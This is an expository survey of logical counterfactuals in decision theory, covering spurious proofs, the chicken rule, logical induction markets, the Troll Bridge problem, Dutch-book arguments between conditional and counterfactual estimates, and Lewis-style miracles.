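The argument relies on the known search order to get from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof before any other". If that step were always valid, the same argument with the five and the ten swapped would prove that the agent takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

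The remedy is to try the highest possible payoff first for every option. If the agent provably avoided an option, that option would then appear to have the highest possible payoff, which makes it hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best result if the designer knows only which options and payoffs are possible. For example, suppose the agent first tries $5 for one option and $10 for another. If the second option pays $10, the agent takes it, even if the first would have paid $20.

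### The chicken rule

Vladimir Nesov had already found a more direct remedy: before evaluating anything, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take some option, and if it finds one, it takes that option at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which Vladimir Slepnev posted in 2011, makes this instruction the first step of an algorithm:

1. If Peano arithmetic proves that A() is not a, for some option a, return a.
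2. For each option a, find a payoff u such that Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = a, then U() = u". If some option has no such payoff, give up.
3. Return the option with the highest payoff.

In the comments, Nesov words the rule as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". People usually call the rule "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

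If everything that Peano arithmetic proves is true, the agent never has to obey this perverse-looking rule, which requires it to take exactly the options it has ruled out. Suppose that arithmetic proved that the agent won't take the five. The agent would then take the five, making the proved statement false. So there is no such proof, for the five or for any other option. Every supposition in the loop, including the false ones, is therefore consistent with everything the agent can prove.

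Spurious values then also disappear. Arithmetic proves from the text of U() that the ten leads to $10. If it also proved that the ten leads to $0, the two results would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, and there is no such proof. So the ten is worth exactly $10 and the five exactly $5, whichever bill the agent takes. The agent still values the five at $5 when the other option is a one-dollar bill. The method therefore satisfies invariance in these problems. Slepnev's post uses the same argument to show that the agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

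Arithmetic can't derive this agent's output, even though the output is fixed, because the agent uses an oracle. For an ordinary program that halts, a list of its steps proves its output, but this agent's steps include oracle answers of the form "no such proof exists". An inconsistent system proves everything, so confirming even one of these answers would prove that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

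Vladimir Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, adapts the rule to agents without an oracle. Such an agent's output will eventually be provable in arithmetic, but the agent only needs to ensure that it can't find the proof before it decides. Suppose that the proofs of the correct payoffs for the two bills are at most 1,000 symbols long, and that the agent searches proofs in order of length. If a proof of at most 1,000 symbols gave a false payoff for the ten, the agent could combine it with the proof of the correct payoff to prove, in a little over 2,000 symbols, that it won't take the ten. So the agent first checks all proofs up to, for example, 2,100 symbols and does the opposite of any prediction about itself that it finds. If everything provable in arithmetic is true, there are no such predictions to find, so none of the shorter proofs gives a false payoff.

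A commenter objected that the number 2,100 is part of the agent's program, so raising it may lengthen the honest proofs, which may then require a higher number. Nesov agreed that this could happen, but replied that the designer needs a bound on the length of the honest proofs that still holds after the number is raised. Bills whose payoffs follow from the text of U() alone have such a bound, because the proofs of those payoffs don't involve how the agent works.

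An agent that follows the chicken rule can still cooperate in games that depend on prediction, even though it can't predict its own action. The rule blocks only unconditional predictions, such as "the agent cooperates." The agent may still be able to prove "if the agent cooperates, its opponent cooperates," and it needs only conditionals like this to see that cooperating leads to a better outcome.

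Nesov also considered a harder case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. Whatever the agent supposes about its own choice, the simulation gives the same prediction, so taking both boxes always looks $1,000 better, and the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. The agent might protect the prediction as it protects its own output, by taking both boxes if it proves too early that the predictor expects it to take one. Nesov left proving that this works as an open problem. Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world it should avoid predicting, and Nesov conjectured that it may be good to protect all sorts of facts, as long as they remain predictable given the agent's choice.

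Benson-Tilsen calls the chicken rule not wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and he doubts whether an agent that could edit its own program would keep the rule. It would also be a terrible rule for people, because a walker who concluded that she would certainly not jump into a lake would have to jump. The rule is harmless only because the agent's proofs are never wrong. If one of the agent's axioms were false, it might prove that it won't take the worst option, and take that option for that reason.

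### The odd models behind unchosen options

Even if the axioms are true, one can ask what an agent is considering when it supposes that it takes an option it will not take. Benja Fallenstein used models to answer this question.

A *model* of Peano arithmetic is a structure in which all the axioms are true. One model consists of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Others also contain numbers larger than all of these. A statement that arithmetic neither proves nor refutes is true in some models and false in others. For each option, the chicken rule ensures that arithmetic does not refute the statement that the agent takes it, so the agent takes it in at least one model. A conditional such as "if A() = 5, then U() = 5" is provable exactly when U() = 5 in every model in which A() = 5. The models therefore serve the same purpose as impossible worlds, but they don't have to be ranked by closeness.

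Proofs have code numbers, so "X is provable" means that some number is the code of a proof of X. In a model with extra numbers, one of them may meet the definition of such a code even though X has no real proof. The sentence "X is provable" is then true in that model.

Suppose that an agent with the chicken rule really takes the ten, and consider a model in which it takes the five. Real proofs exist in every model, so in this one too the five provably leads to $5 and the ten to $10. If it were not "provable" that the agent avoids either bill, each bill would have only one "provable" payoff, since two payoffs for the same bill would refute taking it. The agent would then compare $5 with $10 and take the ten. Since it takes the five in this model, the chicken rule must have applied. That is, the agent takes the five because it is "provable" that it doesn't. This gives Fallenstein's finding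 that the agent takes an unchosen option only in models where it is "provable" that it doesn't.

This does no harm with two bills, because a bill's payoff doesn't depend on what is provable. Fallenstein constructed a problem with two options and three outcomes in which a payoff does depend on what is provable. In dollar terms, the agent can take a five-dollar bill or an envelope. The envelope contains $10 unless Peano arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it is empty. A program with the single instruction "take the envelope" gets $10, because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that the program leaves the envelope.

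The agent in the example works down from the best outcome instead of using an explicit chicken rule, with much the same effect. It takes the bill because Peano arithmetic proves statement C, "if the agent takes the envelope, then it is provable that the agent doesn't take the envelope."

1. Suppose that C is provable. Then it is also provable that the envelope leads to $0, because the envelope is empty whenever it is provable that the agent doesn't take it.
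2. Suppose also that the agent takes the envelope. Its search goes from $10 to $5 to $0, and it can prove that the bill leads to $5, so it never gets as far as $0. It must therefore have taken the envelope because of a proof that the envelope leads to $10 or to $5.
3. Together with the proof that the envelope leads to $0, this makes it provable that the agent doesn't take the envelope.
4. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

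It follows that taking the envelope provably leads to $0. The agent therefore values the envelope at $0 and takes the $5, although it seems it would have found $10 if it had taken the envelope. The proof is valid, and the envelope is worth $0 in every model in which the agent takes it. But in all of these models, the envelope is empty because there is a "proof" that the agent won't take it.

Fallenstein considered whether this matters, since every agent does badly on some problem. For any given agent, one can design a problem that punishes whoever chooses what that agent chooses, so that agent always loses. But it has no reason to regret its choice, because if it had chosen differently, the problem would have punished that choice instead. In the envelope problem, by contrast, the agent seems to have had a better option.

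The screening test from *Third-person counterfactuals* doesn't detect the error. Both of its conditions hold, because the envelope provably leads to $0 and it isn't provable that the agent avoids the envelope. The test guards well against spurious counterfactuals that follow from a refuted supposition, but here the value is wrong even though the supposition isn't refuted.

This derivation applies to agents that search for proofs in Peano arithmetic, and stronger axioms can help. A theorem by Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran covers problems in which the outcome provably depends only on which option an agent takes, not on how it decides. For each such problem, some true addition to the axioms lets the agent that works down from the best outcome do as well as any agent could. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reduces these additions to one kind, a sufficiently strong consistency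 assumption, and reports that the theorem should also hold for agents with an explicit chicken rule. The theorem does not cover the envelope problem, because the envelope's contents depend on what is provable about the agent. One can set a similar trap for an agent with stronger axioms by making the contents depend on what those axioms prove.

### Telling genuine consequences from spurious ones

Several proposed repairs try to pick out the genuine conditionals directly. One judges a conditional by the length of its proofs. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that a conditional is silly if the quickest way to prove it is to refute its antecedent or to prove its consequent outright. Slepnev replied that one can tweak a formal system to make some proofs longer, so any guarantee would depend on details of the system that nobody knew how to reason about.

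Scott Garrabrant made a related conjecture that if a short proof leads from a supposition to one result, and only a much longer proof or none leads to the opposite result, then the first result is what would really follow. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 1 pays $10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and $0 if it isn't. Option 2 pays $5. The agent takes option 1 if Peano arithmetic proves that option 1 leads to $10, and otherwise takes option 2.

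Since arithmetic is consistent, option 1 ought to be worth $10. Yet arithmetic proves that it leads to $0:

1. Suppose that the agent takes option 1 and does not get $0. Then it gets $10, so arithmetic is consistent.
2. Since the agent takes option 1, its search must have succeeded, so arithmetic proves that option 1 leads to $10.
3. Arithmetic can confirm that the search succeeded. It therefore also proves that the agent takes option 1 and gets $10.
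4. The agent gets $10 only if arithmetic is consistent, so arithmetic proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's theorem, arithmetic is then inconsistent, which contradicts line 1.

There is no proof that option 1 leads to $10, so on Garrabrant's conjecture $0 is what the agent would really get. Limiting the agent's search doesn't help. If it covers proofs of up to n symbols, the argument for $0 grows only in proportion to the logarithm of n, while any proof of $10 has to be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and take option 1. The chicken rule wouldn't help either, because arithmetic doesn't refute taking option 1. (The Troll Bridge problem turns similar reasoning against agents that use probabilities.)

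The post traces the error to line 2, which reasons backwards from the choice to the search that caused it. Drescher's agent made the same mistake when it inferred from choosing A6 that A6 must be the best action. Causal models prevent this by cutting a variable off from its causes before setting its value. A proof search does not, because it can use any true statement about the agent's program as a premise. The proof in the envelope problem has the same flaw, because it also reasons backwards from the agent taking the envelope to why it would have done so.

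Another complaint about the chicken rule is that it covers only the agent's output, not events that accompany the output. For example, an agent might always picture a number just before choosing it, and a scan might prove that the agent pictures only a five. If it is also provable that an agent that takes the ten pictures a ten, then taking the ten leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff can be proved. But the two proofs together also prove that the agent doesn't take the ten, which triggers the chicken rule. The rule therefore covers this case if the agent has an oracle; otherwise, the agent has to check proofs long enough to include the combined proof.

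Uncertainty about the situation doesn't solve the problem either, unless it makes the agent sometimes act at random. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent only 95% sure it faces the two bills can still go through the usual spurious proof for the case in which it does face them.

A more promising repair is to ask what the universe would return if a simple program such as "return 5" ran in place of A(). That program doesn't search for proofs, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply, and the five is worth $5 whatever the agent does. Benson-Tilsen grants that this gives correct values when the outcome depends only on the option taken. He keeps the harder question about A() itself because he wants to understand agents that can recognize copies of themselves by deduction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, an agent that replaces only its own program with "defect" concludes that defecting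 brings 3, because the copy still cooperates. To get the right value of 1, it has to replace the copy as well. A commenter on Slepnev's post noted that if we could find every instance of the agent in the world, we would have solved the problem that the proofs were supposed to solve.

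## Evaluating options by conditional probability: rare choices, exploration and the Troll Bridge

Most payoffs depend partly on chance, so an agent that relies on proof can rarely prove what an option will lead to. Evidential decision theory (EDT) values options by conditional probability, so it needs neither proofs nor impossible worlds. But the calculation relies on the agent's forecast of its own choice, and a good forecast gives a very low or zero probability to the options the agent won't choose.

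### Options with probability zero

Suppose the agent with the two bills is certain that it will take the ten. Valuing the five by conditional probability then means dividing zero by zero. If v is the value of the five, the laws of probability require only that v × 0 = 0, so v could be any number, including 5, −1,000 or 1,000,000.

Recent models of agents that are part of their own environment have the same problem. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and plans by conditioning on the action it is considering. Unless its beliefs are restricted, it may give zero probability to an action that its policy could still take, which leaves its forecast of what follows that action undefined. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies similar variants of AIXI, an idealized learning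 agent. The paper finds it hard to guarantee anything useful about the sequence of actions such an agent must predict, so it treats the sequence as if an adversary had chosen it.

A designer can supply the missing numbers by hand. The agent in *Unintended Consequences* (2026) has a conditional probability system, which specifies what it would believe after each event, including events it gives zero probability. The paper uses the system for observations that the agent had ruled out, which play no part in its choice of action. A designer could also use one for unchosen options, and a system that assigned the five a value of $5 whatever the agent expected to do would satisfy invariance. But that figure would come from the designer, since the agent's ordinary probabilities are compatible with any other figure.

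*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) excludes such cases instead. Hoang divides an agent into Emma, who forms beliefs, and Dan, who decides. Emma can't compare Dan's options if she is certain what he will decide, so Hoang assumes that she gives each option a nonzero probability. Hoang justifies this by arguing that Dan may change slightly before he runs his computation, even if Emma has inspected him closely.

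This is realistic for a physical machine. But if Emma knows that Dan's program returns the ten, her probability for the five is just the probability that something has happened to Dan.

### An option taken only by accident

Evaluating options by conditional probability can go wrong, as in Soares's cosmic-ray case from the MIRI exchange. An agent choosing between $1 and $100 is certain that it will take the $1 unless a cosmic ray strikes its brain, which would leave it with a $1,000 hospital bill. It therefore values taking the $100 at −$900.

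The result changes if the agent has some doubt about its habits. Suppose that the chance of a ray is one in a million.

| Chance that the agent normally takes the $100 | Chance that a ray hit it, given that it takes the $100 | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −$900 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% | −$400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | $9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $90 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | $99.90 |

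The $1 is worth almost exactly $1 in every row, so the agent prefers the $100 in the last three. The error is serious only if a deliberate choice of the $100 is about as unlikely as an accident. An agent with ordinary doubts about itself will therefore take the $100. An agent that knows its own program well may have no such doubts. If it starts in one of the first two rows, it keeps taking the $1 and never gets evidence against its estimate.

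The table also shows that the method violates invariance, since the value of the $100 depends on how likely the agent is to choose it. The forecast made no difference to the woman deciding between the train and the bus, because a signal fault was equally likely whichever she took. Here, taking the $100 is evidence of an accident, and the evidence is strongest when the agent is least likely to take the $100 on purpose.

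### Exploring on purpose

An obvious remedy is to have the agent take every option occasionally. In machine learning, *exploration* often means choosing at random with a small probability. Suppose Soares's agent decides by tossing a coin one time in a thousand. It then takes the $100 by exploring about 500 times as often as because of a ray, so the expected value of taking the $100 is about $98. The agent therefore takes it whenever it isn't exploring.

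Exploration gives each option a positive probability, so the formula always yields a value. If the agent faces the same problem many times, it builds a record of what each option led to and can value chosen and unchosen options from experience. But the record of the chosen option consists mostly of deliberate choices, while that of an unchosen option consists only of random trials. Garrabrant (2017) points out in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that these are two different ways of taking an action. They may take different amounts of time to compute, and one may be easier to predict than the other.

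Exploring can also be very harmful. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski notes that an agent that must explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. A commenter on *What would I do?* observes that people often work out what an action would lead to without trying it, because they assume that the world follows simple rules. Strictly speaking, diving into a sewer might lead to a reward, and people who never dive will not find out. An agent that relies on simple rules can often avoid the experiment.

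Even free exploration can give misleading results when a predictor is involved. In one of Garrabrant's examples, an agent receives the bill it takes, plus $1 for each percentage point of probability it assigns to taking the $5 bill. Suppose exploration keeps this probability between 1% and 99%.

| | The agent usually takes the five | The agent usually takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| It takes the five this time | $5 + $99 = $104 | $5 + $1 = $6 |
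| It takes the ten this time | $10 + $99 = $109 | $10 + $1 = $11 |

A random trial can't be predicted from the agent's beliefs, so the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes in that trial. The ten brings $5 more in both columns, so the agent learns to take it and usually earns $11, though it would usually earn $104 if it habitually took the five. It likewise learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an equally powerful opponent that tries to imitate it, because its random defections don't affect the opponent's prediction.

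Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in 2021 that this limit applies to all reinforcement learners that estimate the values of actions from experience. Such a learner can settle on a policy only if every action the policy selects is the best one given that the learner follows the policy. The habit of taking the five doesn't meet this condition, because an agent with that habit gets $109 when it takes the ten.

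A stronger predictor would remove the difficulty. If it could predict when the agent would explore and which bill it would take, only the random trials with the five would earn the bonus, so the agent would learn to take the five. Hoang reaches a similar conclusion about Newcomb's problem without exploration. Taking both boxes has the higher conditional value if the player believes that the predictor knows no more than she does, and taking one box has the higher value only if she expects the predictor to know much more about her decision.

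Hoang also proves that an agent can't always choose the option with the highest conditional value. Suppose there are ten boxes, and a predictor knows how likely Emma thinks Dan is to choose each one. The predictor puts a prize in the first box that Emma thinks Dan has at most a 10% chance of choosing. Emma can work out which box this is, so she is at least 90% sure that Dan will choose an empty one. If she changes her forecast, the prize may be in a different box, but she is still at least 90% sure that he will miss it.

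### Learning from a market in statements

An agent that has not finished computing its output is logically uncertain about it. Ordinary probability theory is little help here because it gives every logical truth probability 1 from the start. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed *logical induction* in 2016 to handle this kind of uncertainty.

The method works like a betting market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell shares in statements of arithmetic, and a share pays $1 if its statement turns out to be true. A theorem prover proves or disproves more and more statements as trading goes on. A share's price serves as the statement's probability, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader that runs efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. For example, suppose about a tenth of the digits in some long calculation are sevens and nobody can see any further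 pattern. If shares in "the next digit is a seven" cost much more or less than 10 cents, a trader could profit by betting on the frequency, so the price settles near 10 cents long before anyone computes the digit.

Traders can also make conditional bets. If the agent takes the five, the market refunds any bet on what happens if it takes the ten. Garrabrant shows that these refunds can keep an agent taking the five forever. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money and uses it to hold the conditional value of the five at $5 and the conditional value of the ten at $0. The agent takes the five, so the trader's accurate bets on the five break even and the market refunds its absurd bets on the ten. The trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round.

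A commenter suggested adding traders who keep the probability of every option above some minimum. Sam Eisenstat, who developed many of the examples in this field, replied that this would not make the bad trader lose money, because its bets on the ten remain void until the agent takes the ten, however probable the market considers that. Eisenstat added that the market can solve this particular problem if it respects simple logical relations and gives probability 1 to anything with a known proof, because the payoffs follow from the program's text. But learning is meant to handle payoffs that the agent lacks the computing power to prove.

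Other schemes try to train the estimates for untaken actions directly. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen runs a separate market for each action and tells the traders which action to consider. This yields a full set of predictions for every action, but the scheme scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took. Traders can therefore predict anything about the other actions without penalty, and Benson-Tilsen expects the scheme to produce spurious counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Induction* assigns values to statements in impossible worlds by proof length. This gives the agent definite answers about untaken actions, but Eisenstat had already found a case in which proof length picks out the wrong consequence.

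### The Troll Bridge

Exploration is closely related to the chicken rule, which makes an agent take an option if it proves that it won't. Other versions of the rule apply when the option's probability is zero, or when it is below some small threshold. Exploring at random has much the same effect, since no option is then completely ruled out. *Troll Bridge*, in which Demski presents results by Eisenstat, sets out this series and describes a problem where the precaution works against the agent.

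An agent wants to cross a bridge that has a troll living under it. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as faulty logic, the troll blows up the bridge. Crossing safely is worth +10, wading through the stream is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it explodes is worth −10. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, an earlier post by Eisenstat, describes the same difficulty with the same payoff structure but without the troll.

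Suppose the agent tries to prove each action's payoff and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can prove that choosing the stream gives 0, so it crosses only if it proves that crossing gives +10. Let D be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10."

1. Suppose that D is provable.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Then it has found a proof that crossing leads to +10.
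3. Arithmetic can confirm that this search succeeded, so it proves that the agent crosses. It therefore proves both that the agent gets +10 and, by line 1, that the agent gets −10.
4. So arithmetic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if D is provable, D is true. Arithmetic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it also proves D.

The agent concludes that crossing leads to −10 and wades through the stream instead. But arithmetic is consistent, so the troll would have left the agent alone if it had crossed.

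Demski accepts the agent's decision not to cross. The bridge is safe only if arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that acts only on proofs can't show that crossing is safe. But the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode seems wrong. It should be unsure, yet it reasons as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent by crossing.

Some readers found the agent's reasoning sensible. One put it this way: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent, and I had better not cross. Demski agreed that this reasoning isn't obviously faulty. Another reader pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that if an agent has a different default, one can adjust the troll to punish crossing for whatever counts as a dumb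 reason for that agent.

### Refusing a risk of a millionth

An agent that weighs risks should be able to avoid this problem, because it could judge the troll very unlikely to blow up the bridge, and cross. Demski therefore considers an agent that uses conditional probabilities and gives probability 1 to whatever is provable and 0 to whatever is refutable. If crossing has probability 0, the agent crosses, and if not crossing has probability 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise, it takes the action with the higher conditional expected value, or goes through the stream if the two are tied. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because crossing had probability 0.

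1. Suppose that D is provable. If crossing has a positive probability, its expected value is then −10, which is less than the 0 for the stream.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can't have done so because crossing had the higher expected value, so it must have crossed because crossing had probability zero.
3. The troll punishes crossing for this reason, so the agent gets −10.
4. So if D is provable, D is true, and by Löb's theorem D is provable.

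The agent is therefore certain that crossing would bring −10, and it doesn't cross. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the loss. If the explosion reduced the agent's utility by only a millionth of a unit, an agent that weighed a gain of 10 against this loss would cross unless it was more than 99.99999% sure that the bridge would explode. Demski's agent would still refuse, because it is certain of the loss and so gives the possible gain no weight. Both options have positive probability, so the formula is defined, yet the agent makes what looks like a plain mistake.

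This can happen even if the agent doesn't know every logical truth, because it only has to accept the proofs it finds, and this one is short. Experience doesn't reliably protect it either. Demski describes an agent that uses logical induction, explores at random and faces the bridge repeatedly. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses to explore or if arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent may cross successfully for a long time, earning +10 whenever it crosses on purpose, but it stops crossing once it finds the proof.

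(A troll that punishes exploration can also mislead an ordinary reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning. But if such a learner starts with a high enough estimate of crossing, it crosses deliberately, gets +10 and keeps crossing. Demski thinks this case is less worrying because the outcome depends on the learner's initial beliefs.)

Versions of logical induction differ in how strongly proofs affect probabilities. *Passing Troll Bridge* reports that if prices jump to 100% as soon as a statement is proved, the agent probably learns not to cross. The original version lacks this feature, but a loophole appears to allow the same failure. Demski accepts that a looser connection between proofs and probabilities can block the argument, but objects that it would be strange to want an agent to take proofs less seriously just in this case, when tightening the connection normally improves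 its beliefs.

Demski traces the problem to something that proof search and EDT have in common. Both evaluate an action by adding it to what the agent knows and working out what follows, as they would with an observation. If someone sees this agent crossing the bridge, it is reasonable for her to infer that something has gone wrong with its reasoning and to expect an explosion. One commenter therefore argued that these are the right conditionals for an onlooker but not for the agent while it decides, and Demski agreed. The agent has to ask what crossing would bring about, and it should not treat the crossing as evidence about why it crossed. (Demski makes a similar point about chess players who reject a move because only a bad player would make it.)

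CDT is designed to avoid inferences of this kind. In a classic example, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who treats her smoking as evidence of the lesion may refuse to smoke, although refusing does nothing for her health. Demski regards the Troll Bridge as a better version of this example. This might suggest that the agent should replace conditional probability with some kind of counterfactual.

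### Bets that expose a disagreement

Demski argues that this would expose an agent to a guaranteed loss. Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimate of an action's outcome differs from its conditional estimate. While choosing, it values bets by the counterfactual estimate, but before or after the choice it values them by its ordinary probabilities. A bookmaker who knows both estimates can sell the agent a bet at one of these times and buy it back for less at another. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*, and they usually take willingness to accept one as a sign of incoherent beliefs.

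Suppose the woman in Damascus follows CDT and is evenly divided between staying and fleeing. She knows that Death will find her, but when she evaluates either city under CDT, she gives herself a 50% chance of survival. A bookmaker offers her, as part of her choice, a bet that costs $1 and pays $3 if she survives. It seems to be worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so she accepts. Once she has acted, but before she learns anything new, he offers her 50 cents in return for a promise to pay him $3 if she survives. She is now certain that she won't survive, so she accepts this too. She loses 50 cents whether or not she survives, because she has paid $1 and received 50 cents, and the two $3 payments would cancel out.

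Foreseeing the second offer doesn't help her, because the bookmaker will make it whether or not she takes the first bet, and the first bet still looks worth taking under CDT.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, reach a similar result with a simpler case. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whatever the buyer believes about the prediction, he must think at least one box has a 50% or greater chance of containing the $3. Under CDT, that box is worth at least $1.50, so he buys. But whichever box he buys contains the money only 25% of the time, so on average he gets 75 cents for his dollar. In a second scenario, the seller lets him avoid the sale by paying her 20 cents the day before.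 Under CDT, he expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays, although he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

Demski concludes from such cases that counterfactual estimates should equal conditional ones. Among other assumptions, the argument requires that the agent give the action a positive probability just before it decides. A deterministic agent that already knows its output does not do this, and one critic asked where the probabilities were supposed to come from. Demski answered that agents with limited computing power usually don't know their output in advance. However, the bookmaker's profit shrinks in proportion to the action's probability. If the agent is certain not to take an option, the bookmaker makes no profit, so the argument puts no limit on that option's value.

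If the probabilities come from exploration, the agent may also escape a sure loss. Suppose it buys a bet on an option it takes only when it explores, and sells the bet back only when it deliberately chooses something else. The bet is already worthless when the agent sells it, and the agent still holds the bet when exploration selects the option.

Another assumption is that the agent's randomizing controls what it does. abramdemski (2018) calls this the hardest of the remaining assumptions to accept in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*. The cosmic-ray case violates it, because a ray makes the agent do something it did not select. If a conditional estimate mainly reflects such accidents, it is hard to see why a counterfactual estimate should match it.

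### Conditional bets as the starting point

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski tries to satisfy the betting argument with an agent that also crosses the bridge. He proposes that the two estimates should agree in the situations the agent really meets, but that the agent should not compute one from the other, so that they can differ within a hypothetical argument.

Suppose the agent's counterfactual estimates are +10 for crossing and 0 for the stream. The Troll Bridge argument begins by supposing that crossing provably leads to −10. This would lower the conditional estimate for crossing but need not lower the counterfactual one. The agent might therefore still cross because crossing looked good, and the troll doesn't punish that. The step from "the agent crosses" to "the troll blows up the bridge" fails, and there is no proof that crossing leads to −10. The conditional estimate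 can then also be +10, so there is no disagreement between the two estimates for a bookmaker to exploit.

This requires a reason for the two estimates to agree in practice. Demski first considers a permissive theory that requires little more than a version of centering, on which whatever the agent believes would follow from an action must be true if it takes the action. This isn't enough to make the estimates agree. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Some traders assume that the contents don't depend on the choice. If the agent is equally likely to take one box or both, they value one-boxing at $5 and two-boxing at $6. Other traders value one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $1.

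When the agent takes one box and gets $10, the second group has predicted better. But the first group concludes that the opaque box was full and that taking both would have brought $11. Nothing can test this claim, so the price of the counterfactual about two-boxing can stay at $11 forever, and traders who bet on $1 probably never get their money back. With conditional bets, the market would refund their stakes on two-boxing. They would profit from their accurate bets on whatever the agent did, and the agent could learn to take one box.

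Demski therefore suggests treating conditional bets as basic. Normally, one builds a conditional bet out of two ordinary bets, one that the agent will take the action and get a certain payoff, and another that it won't take the action, to cover the loss if it doesn't. If it is provable that crossing leads to −10, then "the agent crosses and gets +10" is refutable, so a conditional bet on +10 built this way becomes worthless. A basic conditional bet would pay out or return the stake under the same conditions, but its price would not have to follow such proofs. If crossing had always gone well, the price could still reflect that record.

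This would depart from the ratio formula that usually defines conditional probability. Many philosophers already reject the formula as a definition because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. But they generally accept the formula when the condition has positive probability, and Demski would allow exceptions even then.

Critics object that this approach lets an agent act on an estimate it can prove wrong. If the agent ignores a proof about the bridge, it might also ignore sound proofs about other things. Demski accepts this drawback, arguing that any agent whose estimates follow every proof will fail at the Troll Bridge. A troll could also punish any agent whose two estimates differ. Demski considers that version unfair because the troll would blow up the bridge for everyone who didn't reason as EDT recommends, and an agent that follows EDT doesn't cross.

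Demski had not constructed a market with these properties, and called the proposal a work in progress. The proposal would probably still need the chicken rule, because the market refunds every bet on an option that the agent never takes, so the price of that option could stay wrong indefinitely.

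## What else would be different if the unchosen option were taken: laws, past and motives

An agent that uses counterfactuals has to settle what else would be different if it took a given option. For the option it will choose, nothing else needs to change, because that option fits the world as it is. But something in the world leads the agent to reject any other option, and that would have to be different for the agent to take it. If the agent counts this extra change among the option's consequences, its valuation of the option depends partly on a change that would not occur if it chose that option.

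### A miracle for every act that doesn't happen

Determinism is the doctrine that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens. If determinism is true and Richard Nixon does not press the button on his washing machine, then any world where he presses it differs from ours either in its laws or in its history at every earlier time.

David Lewis's 1979 account allows our laws to be broken. The closest worlds where Nixon presses the button match ours exactly until shortly before he presses it. Then a *small miracle* occurs, an inconspicuous event that violates our laws. Perhaps a neuron fires in Nixon's brain that did not actually fire. After that, our laws hold again, so the machine starts and his clothes are ready an hour later. The account keeps the past fixed, as CDT requires, and the extra neuron firing normally doesn't matter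 to anyone.

If Nixon does press the button, the closest world where he presses it is our own (by centering), and it contains no miracle, meaning no violation of our laws. So under determinism, the closest world where an agent takes an option contains a miracle exactly when the agent doesn't choose that option.

In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a case in which money depends on this difference. Billy offers Suzie two bets on a proposition P. She takes Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. P is the proposition that the condition of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain that determinism is true.

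| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

If Suzie lowers her hand, which is how she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she raises it to take Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. She knows this in advance, so Bet 2 looks like the obvious choice. CDT recommends Bet 1, because she can't affect the distant past and so must treat P as having the same truth value whichever bet she takes. If p is her credence in P, Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10 dollars, so Bet 1 is $9 better whatever p is.

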